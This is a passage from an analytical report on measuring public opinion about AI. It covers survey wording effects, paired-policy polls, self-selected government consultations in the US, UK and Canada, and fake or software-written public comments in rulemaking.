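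Rethink Priorities' second explanation is that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile robots. Nobody has tested the two explanations against each other by varying the scale and the description separately.

A "not sure" option should remove some non-attitudes by letting people without an opinion say so, but it does not remove acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Cruz and colleagues gave a random subset of respondents a "not sure" option, and on the Bovitz panel the wording of the statement affected answers most among people who had that option.

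Pollsters then have to decide how to report respondents who are unsure. In the AI Policy Institute's question about a ban or no regulation, 19 percent were not sure, including a third of those who had not voted for Trump or Harris in 2024. Leaving out the unsure raises support for the ban from 63 percent to 79 percent.

### Contrasts and descriptions

In its 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities tested two wordings of a statement of concern about present harms from AI, such as biased algorithms and violations of privacy. About 1,400 people read the plain statement, and about 1,400 others read a version that put these harms ahead of more speculative risks. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 for the plain statement and 1.0 for the version with the contrast. People evidently cared about present harms but were less willing to dismiss the speculative ones.

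The scores also help check for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. People who agreed that AI poses significant danger also tended to agree with the ethics statements, which could be due to acquiescence alone. But they tended to disagree that AI development should speed up, so most seem to have read the statements.

Descriptions of AI itself may matter less than critics fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether people view AI differently after reading about it in human terms. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the readers got versions in which models "think" and "make decisions", while the other half's versions described patterns and mechanisms. Everyone answered questions before and after reading,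 and 815 people passed the reading test.

The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are if the language had an effect with how probable they are if it had none. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. This is some evidence against attributing Monmouth's result to the phrase "computers that can think for themselves", although articles about today's systems are quite different from a one-line definition of AI.

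Another 97 of the participants read articles warning of catastrophe, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. They came to see AI's effect on society much less favourably, with a Bayes factor of more than 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, but this result is weaker because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of the change. Even so, what a text says about AI seems to matter more than whether it makes AI sound human. Pollsters therefore have more reason to worry about mentioning "extreme risks" in an introduction, as the Future of Life Institute's pollsters did, than about saying that AI "thinks".

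### Ranking three policies by pairs

The AI Policy Institute's poll of June 10–11, 2026 best illustrates how the alternatives offered change an answer. It offered 1,007 likely voters three policies, two at a time. Under "no regulation", users would be responsible for any illegal activity and developers would face no new rules. Under a ban, building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal until research had proved it safe. Under "regulatory guardrails", developers would have to meet safety and security standards that prevent extreme risks, including AI that helps make bioweapons or evades human control. The institute asked the same kind of question about data centres in the respondent's own community.

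| Choice | AI systems | Local data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 73% to 6% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 47% to 38% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 57% to 21% |

For AI systems, the public prefers mandatory standards to both the ban and no regulation, and prefers the ban to no regulation. These results form a consistent ranking, which paired votes don't always do, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A even when every voter has consistent preferences.

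The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) list all 1,007 respondents under each of the three pairs, so the same people answered all three questions, and simple arithmetic can show how their answers must overlap. The institute's report says that it used split samples for several topics, so that different respondents saw different wordings, but everyone saw these three pairs.

People whose first choice is a ban should choose it over both standards and no regulation. Only 21 percent chose the ban over standards, so it can be the first choice of at most 21 percent. At least 44 percent (78 + 66 − 100) chose standards over both alternatives, and at least 29 percent (63 + 66 − 100) chose the ban over no regulation but standards over the ban.

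The claim that "63 percent want a ban" is misleading because, although 63 percent chose a ban, it leaves out the alternative they were offered. Two-thirds of them, 42 of the 63 points, did not choose the ban once standards were available. The claim that "two-thirds reject a ban" would mislead in the other direction, since at least 29 percent of voters belong to both majorities. The institute reports this fairly, publishing all three results and interpreting the support for a ban as a refusal to leave AI unregulated.

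The relevant pair depends on what a legislature can pass. The 66 to 21 result would be the guide if Congress could agree on standards, and the 63 to 17 result would be the guide if standards had failed and the only choice left was a ban or nothing.

The options rank in the same order for data centres, but the gap is smaller. Support for a local ban falls by 19 points when respondents can choose standards instead, compared with 42 points for the ban on more powerful AI. The poll's margin of error is 4.2 points, so the 9-point lead of standards over a data centre ban is only just larger than chance could produce. Opposition to data centres is evidently less about missing rules than opposition to more powerful AI is.

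Several features of the poll may have favoured standards. The description of standards lists dangers they would prevent but mentions no drawbacks, such as slower progress or higher prices. The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but these three questions contain no objection to standards. If the survey followed its printed order, respondents had also read about cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and loss of control before reaching these questions. This probably reduced support for "no regulation" most, and is less likely to have turned a majority for a ban into a 45-point lead for standards.

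### Conjoint experiments

In conjoint experiments, respondents choose between two packages of features rather than two single policies. A computer combines the features at random, and researchers work out how much each one adds to a package's chance of being chosen. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

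Each proposal for regulating AI aimed at either people's safety or technological innovation, was written by either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. One pair might include a national safety rule written by a government and an international rule written by firms to promote innovation. Because the features varied at random, the safety and innovation rules were on average the same in every other respect, so a difference in how often people chose them must come from the aim.

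People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. Government authorship and international scope each added about 3 points. The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in three of every seven pairs, so those choices couldn't show which aim people preferred. In the other four-sevenths of pairs, the gap must have been 12 × 7/4, or 21 points, which means people chose the safety proposal about 60.5 percent of the time.

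Careless answers probably also hide some of the preference. About 39 percent of respondents failed a difficult attention check, which told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a question about news sources. If everyone who failed had chosen between proposals at random, the remaining respondents would have picked safety about 67 percent of the time. That is close to the 69 percent of American voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll who preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on AI opportunity.

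Unlike agree-or-disagree statements, the method gives people no "agree" option to favor, and it makes the answer researchers hope for harder to guess because several features change at once. Its main drawback is that people can only choose among the features offered. Lundgren and Tallberg included neither a ban nor an absence of regulation, so their study can't show how many people want AI stopped.

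### Why polls seem to disagree about stopping AI

The share of Americans who choose to stop AI depends mostly on whether they can choose something milder.

| Poll | Proposal | Alternatives | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Six-month pause | Oppose it | 57–69% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Pause on some AI research | Oppose it or stay neutral | 51% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban | No regulation | 63% |
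| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, or two other statements | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban | Mandatory standards | 21% |

These polls ask about different proposals, and the oldest and newest are three years apart. But the two AI Policy Institute figures come from the same people on the same day, with the ban described in almost the same words, so neither events nor sampling can explain the gap between them. Many people choose a pause or a ban to say that someone should do something, and they choose a more moderate option when a poll offers one. The 82 percent who would hold back smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it fit this explanation too, since mandatory standards could meet that demand without stopping all progress.

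Support for oversight persists through much larger changes to the question. The AI Policy Institute asked eight questions about it, five offering a choice between two approaches and three measuring support for a single proposal. Between 59 and 78 percent favoured oversight, and supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two in every question. Support was lowest for government safety testing, in a question that gave both supporters' and critics' arguments. Because the eight questions covered different proposals, the range can't isolate the effect of wording. But respondents preferred oversight to voluntary review, company-led standards and a focus on innovation, so their support is unlikely to depend on one particular phrase.

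Earlier polls found support for regulating AI, but the level of support varied. Monmouth found 55 percent in favour of a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and Rethink Priorities found 70 percent with very similar wording. A Harris-MITRE poll in November 2022 found 82 percent in favour of government regulation in general. In all seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg studied, average agreement that AI requires regulation was above the midpoint of the scale. The preference for safety over innovation also appeared in every country, though in China it was not statistically significant.

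Support for working with other countries depends more on how the question is asked. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans supported shared safety standards. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a May survey that made 1,002 registered voters choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. Many Republicans apparently don't mind cooperation when asked only whether they support it, but prefer independence when that is the alternative.

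## Who answers open government consultations on AI

Between December 2024 and October 2025, the British, American and Canadian governments each asked the public about AI and received between 10,000 and 12,000 responses. Few polls reach that many people, but these people chose to respond, and a large number of responses does not correct for that. A government can still learn things from a consultation that it cannot learn from a poll, such as why a proposed rule would fail.

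### The US request for an AI Action Plan

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on February 6, 2025, invited ideas for a national plan. US officials had already decided that the plan would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. The notice listed about 20 topics, including chips, energy, risks, intellectual property and export controls, but not AGI. It had no questionnaire, and respondents could also write about any other AI policy. They had until March 15 to send up to 15 pages, and they had to give their names.

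In late April the White House published 10,068 responses. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), a think tank analysis, counts 9,313 from individuals, or 93 percent. About 95 percent of those were about AI and copyright, and many focused on the effects on artists. More than nine in ten were negative, extremely short and, in IFP's judgement, without substance. About 40 percent were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, despite the rule about names.

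The government published fewer responses than it received because staff removed duplicates and anything that did not address the request, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the responses. The page doesn't include the number removed, so the size of any letter-writing campaign is unknown. The published responses amount to fewer than one for every 25,000 adults, though White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the "huge volume" of comments reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI (White House, 2025).

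A count of the responses that mention AGI or superintelligence is hard to find. About 95 percent of individuals wrote about copyright, so fewer than 500 can have written only about other subjects, and few can have written only about AGI. *The People Have Spoken*, by the Harvard researchers Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), comes closest to a count. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to give each response up to two of six labels. One label, "Safety Advocate", covered people who put long-term and catastrophic risks first. The researchers describe this group as small and name Anthropic as its most vocal member, but the label also covers concerns unrelated to AGI.

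Some respondents did raise the subject. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, warned of existential risks in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. Davis (2025), writing as an individual, warned that humans could lose control of "machines that can do everything humans can do and more". That phrase describes AGI without naming it, so a search of the published responses for "AGI" and "superintelligence" would miss passages like it.

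### What the plan took from the responses

The White House released its 28-page plan on July 23, 2025. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with the 755 responses that did not come from individuals.

| Request | Who often made it | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Protect creative works from use in AI training | Nearly all individuals, many organisations | Did not mention copyright |
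| Pass a national privacy law | Organisations | Left it out |
| Set guardrails for high-risk uses of AI | Organisations | Left them out, apart from support for research and testing |
| Invest in AI education and retraining | Organisations | Included it |
| Expand energy supply and data centres | Organisations | Included it, and added cuts to environmental rules |
| Act against "woke AI" | A few organisations | Made it a top priority |

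Individuals therefore got almost nothing on the subject most of them wrote about. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns. Individuals had written more about what AI does to people's lives.

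This doesn't show that companies' responses shaped the plan. President Trump had ordered the removal of barriers to AI development on January 23, two weeks before anyone could respond, so companies that asked for light regulation were asking for what he already wanted. The notice also contained no draft of the plan, so nobody can compare versions from before and after the comments.

Carvão and colleagues quote Google and Meta asking for federal law to override state rules on AI. The plan proposed a weaker version of this, which would limit federal AI funding for states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective. IAPP nonetheless treats this proposal, among others, as the administration's own idea.

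According to the AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation*, more than 90 organisations, including labour unions and consumer groups, launched a "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the White House released its own plan. They called the administration's approach "a massive handout to the tech industry".

Outside analysts made little use of the individual responses either. IFP drew its 4,784 policy recommendations from 721 responses by organisations. Carvão and colleagues kept most individuals but put them in a "Civil Society" group of 9,318 that also included JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. They based their detailed account of what civil society wants on a close reading of 14 responses, three of them from large companies. They also discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that began "AI has no place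 in the future of America." This filter is reasonable for collecting policy proposals, but it removes some of the firmest opposition from any account of what respondents think of AI.

Excluding responses from individuals may also lose useful material. If slightly over 90 percent of them lacked substance, up to about 900 had some, which could be more than the total number of responses from organisations.

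### Britain's consultation on copyright and AI

From December 17, 2024, to February 25, 2025, the British government consulted on a narrower question: how copyright law should treat the training of AI models. It offered four options and said which one it preferred. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a progress report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives the preferences of the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form.

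| Option | Share of online respondents |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Let developers use works unless the owner opts out, with transparency measures (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Let developers use works, with no opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

About 1,400 more responses came by email and generally expressed similar views. DSIT says the results partly reflect the large number of creators who took part. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two options that would let developers use works without a licence.

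Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's review, describes a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rights holders. Over 3,000 responses used template letters or ready-made survey answers. DSIT calls this just under a third of the total, which would be closer to 3,800. The templates did not create the majority for licensing. Removing 3,800 responses, assuming all were online and favoured licensing, would lower support for it only from 88 to 81 percent and raise support for the government's option from 3 to 5 percent. Thousands of people who wrote their own answers also had a stake in the outcome.

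After the consultation closed, the government promised that people would read every response without using AI. About 80 officials recorded the themes in each answer and whether the respondent was positive or negative. The first figures came out in December 2025, more than nine months later.

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 18, dropped the preferred option because of the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the AI sector and in other countries. Creators had argued that opting out would be impractical. Some respondents from AI and research had objected that the option was more restrictive than the rules abroad and would not attract developers to Britain.

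The government decided to gather more evidence and leave copyright law on training unchanged for now. Only 7 percent had wanted the law left unchanged, and the government did not adopt the option that 88 percent had chosen. On a less contested question, it agreed with most of those who answered and proposed ending copyright protection for works made solely by a computer, noting that it had no evidence that the protection was still valuable.

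Ministers also faced pressure from outside the consultation. Parliament was debating the same subject as part of a data bill while the consultation was open, and the government later set up working groups with more than 50 members from the creative and technology industries. The report doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the change of policy.

### Canada's thirty days and four AI models

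Canada's consultation ran from October 1 to 31, 2025, to inform a new national AI strategy. It had 26 questions on eight subjects, from research to security. According to *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official summary by the federal industry department, ISED, the government asked, among other things, how to "accelerate the safe adoption of AI across the economy and public services" and "scale Canadian AI champions and attract investment". It also asked how to strengthen computing infrastructure under Canadian control, and how to build trust, skills and safety. These aims assume that Canada should have more AI, so people who wanted less could say so only in reply to a question about something else.

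In the consultation on Canada's next AI strategy, more than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 answers, an average of fewer than six each to the 26 questions. Eighty-three percent responded as individuals. Only 1,860 said which sector they worked in, and 35 percent of those chose information technology. ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* cites the 35 percent as evidence of broad representation without saying that it is based on answers from only about one participant in six. Among the 3,132 who gave their organisation's location, 7.6 percent named Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

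The department used four AI models to sort the answers into themes: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. Human reviewers checked and refined the results. ISED says this allowed "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time", months faster than traditional methods. The claim about speed is plausible. Canada published its results in February 2026, less than four months after the consultation closed, while Britain took more than twice as long to publish its first figures on a similar number of responses. Even so, the minister, Evan Solomon, put off the strategy itself until 2026 after planning to present it by the end of 2025, according to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*.

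Human rights groups and others objected to the process in an open letter. They said 30 days was too short and the government's task force of advisers leaned toward industry and lacked diversity. The letter led to a rival People's Consultation. People who answered only the rival consultation are missing from the official results, and their absence probably made the official respondents friendlier to AI as a group.

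BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, objected instead that the official summary reports what respondents "strongly emphasized" without giving the number who did, and that the department did not publish the instructions it gave the models. BetaKit therefore counted keywords in the published answers. Words related to economic benefits appeared in 35.6 percent of entries and words related to harms in 34.6 percent. The most common family of words was "ethics", "ethical" and "ethically".

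These counts are only a rough check on the summary, because a response saying that AI will never bring economic growth still contains a keyword for economic benefits. "Industry" and "investment" were also among the ten most common word families, perhaps because the government used those words when it asked for views.

### Whose answers the summary left out

*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) tested Canada's summary in more detail. The study covers the English answers on two subjects, with 2,496 on education and skills and 2,757 on safety and public trust. The official summary has six sentences on each subject. An AI model turned every answer and every summary sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each participant's coverage score is the similarity between their answer and the closest of the six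 sentences. Mahajan classed people as "excluded" if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average.

By this measure, the summary excluded 16.9 percent of participants on education and 15.3 percent on trust. Those totals mean very little. About 16 percent of cases in any bell-shaped distribution lie more than one standard deviation below the average, so an excellent summary could get the same result. The groups of answers that fell below this cutoff are more informative.

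| Group of answers, as labelled by an AI model | Subject | Share "excluded" |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 88% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 79% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 50% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 40% |
| Rejection of AI | Trust | 33% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 0.7% |
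| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 0% |
| Workforce skills | Education | 0% |

Mahajan calls the pattern unambiguous and concludes that the summary left out dissent. Most of the table supports this, but two rows do not. Sceptics of AI in education were almost fully covered, and half of the people who wanted transparency and regulation were "excluded" even though the official text on trust opens by saying that trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance. The score must therefore reflect something besides whether the summary includes a person's view. Answer length may affect it, since short answers scored lower on both subjects. The official text also says that many respondents "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI", so it did include critics.

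The study also compares the official sentences with six answers drawn at random from the participants. The random answers were closer to what people had written. On education, they scored 0.565 on average, against 0.514 for the official sentences. Part of that gap may be due to style, because members of the public tend to write more like each other than like civil servants. The study doesn't include a summary written by people, so it can't show that AI caused the omissions. Officials could test this by having staff summarise a few hundred of the same answers and scoring both versions.

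Readers could judge a summary more easily if they could trace its claims back to the answers. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system they built for a European Commission consultation. It attaches a word-for-word quotation to every topic it finds, so readers can check that somebody raised the topic, though they can't tell which topics the system missed.

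AGI, superintelligence and human extinction do not appear in Canada's official summary of the online answers, even under safety. The department has published all the answers, so researchers could check whether any participants raised these subjects.

### Why 10,000 responses can be worth seven

TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* reported the British result with a headline saying just 3 percent of the public agreed with the government. That 3 percent was about 300 people who filled in an online form. Carvão and colleagues similarly call the American responses a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", although almost all the individual respondents wrote about copyright. In Anthropic's large survey of Americans, by contrast, the most common worry was job loss.

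The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that shows how badly self-selection can mislead. Let *f* be the share of the population that responds. Let *ρ* be the correlation, across the whole population, between responding and holding a certain opinion. If people who hold the opinion are no more likely to respond than anyone else, *ρ* is zero. The gap between the respondents' average and the public's is then

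error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the opinion, which is 0.5 when the public is evenly divided. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of σ/√*n*. Setting the two errors equal and solving for *n* gives the effective sample size, meaning the size of the random sample that would be about as accurate as the consultation:

effective sample size = (*f*/(1 − *f*)) / *ρ*²

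Britain has about 55 million adults, so 10,112 online responses make *f* about 0.00018. Nobody knows *ρ*, because we don't know what the people who didn't respond think. If *ρ* were only 0.005, the effective sample size would be 0.00018/0.000025, or about 7.

Even a correlation of 0.005 is large compared with the tiny share of people who respond. The table below shows what would happen if the public were split 50–50 over licensing.

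| Correlation *ρ* | Responses per 100,000 supporters | Responses per 100,000 opponents | Support the consultation would show | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 50% | about 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 17 | 54% | 184 |
| 0.005 | 25 | 12 | 68% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 5 | 87% | 2 |

An evenly divided public could produce nearly the 88 percent support that Britain's consultation recorded if supporters of licensing were about seven times as likely to respond as opponents. That is plausible because many supporters earn their living from work that AI companies want to use, while most opponents have little at stake. Most Britons may well support licensing, but the consultation is almost no evidence either way.

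Attracting more people would help less than it seems. With *ρ* still at 0.005, the government would need about 1.3 million responses to match a random sample of 1,000. More publicity could make the results less representative if it mainly reached people on one side.

DataGovHub's *Spreadsheets for Public Concerns about AI are Getting Lost in Translation*, a summary of research on AI consultations in three countries, says that none of the three governments made a serious effort to hear from a diverse range of people. This is a stronger criticism than its complaint that less than 1 percent of the population responded, a standard that every opinion poll would also fail. The full study, *Lost in Translation* (2025), found that the mix of respondents varied a great deal with how each government publicised and designed its consultation. Individuals sent 36 percent of the responses in Australia,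 compared with 93 percent for the US request.

### Arguments, evidence and affected interests

Defenders of consultations can reply that consultations are for finding out how a policy would affect people and what the government has overlooked, and that officials who want percentages should commission a poll. For that purpose, one photographer who explains why an opt-out wouldn't work in practice may be more useful than a thousand who tick a box, and it doesn't matter whether photographers are over-represented. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier Canadian consultation, told BetaKit that official summaries are meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was", which would explain why Canada's summary has no numbers.

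*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The paper also examines 2,664 comments on 40 US government notices about AI, using language models to find and classify the sources each comment cited. Comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Individuals cited the fewest sources.

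Citations are an imperfect measure of useful evidence. A company may know from its own records what a rule would cost and have nothing to cite, while a long list of references can support a weak argument. The sample also leaves out most ordinary people, because the researchers dropped 10,452 of the 13,698 comments they collected for being under two pages, and about 80 percent of those dropped came from individuals. Some individuals are experts, though, and *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on US regulations, classed nearly one in ten individual comments as technical. It also found that each kind of organisation focused on its own concerns. Industry wrote mostly about economics, law firms wrote mostly about legal questions, and labour unions wrote about safety more than any other subject. An official who read only one group's comments would miss much of what mattered to the others.

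Self-selection is a problem even when a consultation is only meant to collect arguments, because the government misses the arguments of people who never respond. A musician has a union or collecting society that reports on new consultations, but a school-leaver whose future occupation AGI might eliminate has no such organisation and may not know the consultation exists.

Governments also weaken this defence by quoting the numbers themselves. The White House cited the number of comments as a sign of public interest. ISED calls its consultation the largest in the department's history. The UK government gave several arguments against its preferred option but also wrote that most respondents had rejected it. When officials treat the number of responses as a reason, campaigners have good cause to increase it.

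### Whether mass comment campaigns change rules

Most research on this question concerns US federal regulations. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that proposes a rule generally has to invite and consider comments before issuing the final version. Researchers can then compare the proposed rule with the final one, which was impossible with the AI Action Plan.

Tran and colleagues review research on mass comment campaigns and report that the campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. Partly for that reason, they removed identical and nearly identical comments from their own data. According to *DOCKET*, government systems can filter out campaign comments, though software that writes a different letter for each sender makes this harder.

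In the same review, Tran and colleagues also describe work by Yackee and others showing that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, and that businesses and other well-funded commenters have disproportionate influence. The findings in the review are compatible if an agency pays attention when fifty companies each send their own analysis but not when 50,000 people send the same letter. A study by Love of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 suggests that even comments that get an agency's attention may have little effect. Agencies made no change to the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court.

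Campaigns may achieve something even when they have no measurable influence. Organisers may concentrate on rules that an agency has already made up its mind about. A campaign can also work by alarming legislators or attracting news coverage, which a comparison of two texts doesn't capture.

The British government dropped its plan after rights holders campaigned, but this apparent exception involved a different kind of decision. An American agency writing a rule has to stay within a law that Congress has passed, and letters can't change that law. The British government was deciding what law to propose to Parliament, where many members had already taken up the creators' cause. Political opposition is a good reason to drop a bill, and the template letters were only one sign of it.

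*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal study of AI in government, proposes that agencies count form letters as a sign of how much people care about an issue, but not treat each one as separate technical evidence. It also proposes that agencies disclose how much weight they gave to different kinds of comment. This is fairer than deleting duplicates without saying how many there were, as happened with the US request.

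The number of letters is an imperfect sign even of how much people care, because it depends heavily on who is organising. The Statement on Superintelligence had more than 32,000 signatories soon after its release. If a third of them had each sent a letter in response to the US request, they would have outnumbered all the published responses, and AGI would have replaced copyright as the main subject without any change in public opinion.

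## Comments and survey answers written by software

Nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments that a US agency received on internet regulation in 2017 were fake. Language models have since made fake comments cheaper to write and harder to spot. These models can also answer online polls.

### Four kinds of suspicious comment

People use "fake comments" for several practices, some of which are honest.

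| Comment | Did a real person agree to send it? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Template letter from a real person | Yes | Adds to the count but brings no new argument |
| Comment a real person drafted with AI | Yes | May include invented facts or hide a campaign |
| Comment in a real person's name without consent | No | Misuses the person's name and deceives officials |
| Comment from an invented person | No | Deceives officials |

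Template letters, like those in Britain's copyright consultation, are acceptable because they work much like a petition. Using AI to draft a comment is also acceptable in itself, and it helps people who know how a rule would affect them but write poorly. The problem arises when a campaign uses software to give each supporter a different letter. The supporters are real and have agreed to take part, but officials see thousands of seemingly independent letters where they would once have recognised a template.

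Using someone's name without consent is the worst of the four. *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), advice to agencies from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), warns that the practice harms the people named and may be a crime. It also makes a comment less informative, especially when the supposed author claims first-hand knowledge. Inventing an author misleads officials in the same way but doesn't misuse a real person's name.

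*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, argues that alarm over fake comments is overwrought and rests on a misunderstanding of what the comment process is for. This is persuasive for legal arguments, since a flaw in a rule matters no matter who points it out. But a heating engineer's claim that a new boiler costs twice what the agency estimates is worth much less if the engineer doesn't exist. Officials also cite the number of comments, as the White House did for its AI Action Plan, and fakes inflate that number.

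### The 2017 net neutrality docket

The Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, describes the state investigation that traced most of the fake comments on the proposal.

| Source of fake comments | Position on the rules | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | Repeal them | Over 8.5 million |
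| One 19-year-old in California | Keep them | Over 7.7 million |
| Unidentified group | Keep them | Over 1.6 million |

The fake comments were split almost evenly, with about 9.3 million for the rules and 8.5 million against. The industry campaign had paid marketing firms to recruit supporters, and some firms offered gift cards and other prizes to attract them, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). But the firms copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data stolen in a breach. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and New York penalised three more in 2023. Two of the firms penalised in 2023 had each made up responses for 1.5 million consumers, The Independent reported.

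According to internal documents, the campaign was meant to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, so the fake comments could be useful without changing anyone's mind. The commission went ahead with the repeal.

Much of the fraud was clumsy. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022). Only about 6 percent of the comments were unique. The article concludes that such comments "do not represent a crisis" and that there was no evidence of widespread harm to rulemaking, but it came out seven months before ChatGPT. *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (Farrell and Schneier, 2021) had already argued that investigators caught the net neutrality fakes because they were crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing comments on the same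 scale.

### Southern California's vote on gas appliances

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 opposing messages sent through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. An item before the board usually draws fewer than six comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, calls the messages AI-generated in its headline but says in the text that it isn't clear how the campaign used AI.

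Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied that the campaign used the company's AI tools, but confirmed that clients can use them to personalise messages. He had earlier said that the campaign contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4 percent of them sent a message, a rate that an honest campaign could plausibly achieve.

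The agency's staff contacted roughly 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine, to ask whether they had written the messages. Five replied, and two of them confirmed their messages while three denied any knowledge of them.

If the three remembered correctly, someone sent at least three messages without permission. Five replies are too few to show how common this was. Even if the five people were a random sample of all senders, the true share of unauthorised messages could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The result is weaker still because roughly 170 people didn't reply. If all of them had written their messages, fewer than 2 percent of the people contacted had their names misused, and if none had, nearly 99 percent did. To estimate the share to within 10 points, the agency would need about 96 replies, which would mean contacting some 3,400 people at the same response rate.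 Even then, the people who replied might differ from the rest.

The check also can't show whether AI wrote a message. A person can forge a letter without AI, and someone who willingly signed an AI-written letter would have confirmed it. The agency did not conclude that AI had written the messages.

It is equally uncertain whether the messages decided the vote. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the messages almost certainly influenced the board. In Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, a writer who watched the meeting recalls many members citing concerned citizens. If one opponent had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, by the campaign consultant's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court.

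State lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules. Around San Francisco, opponents of another heating rule have also been accused of using AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company funded the group, which claimed victory when regulators recommended a delay.

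### What US agencies can detect, and what Congress may require

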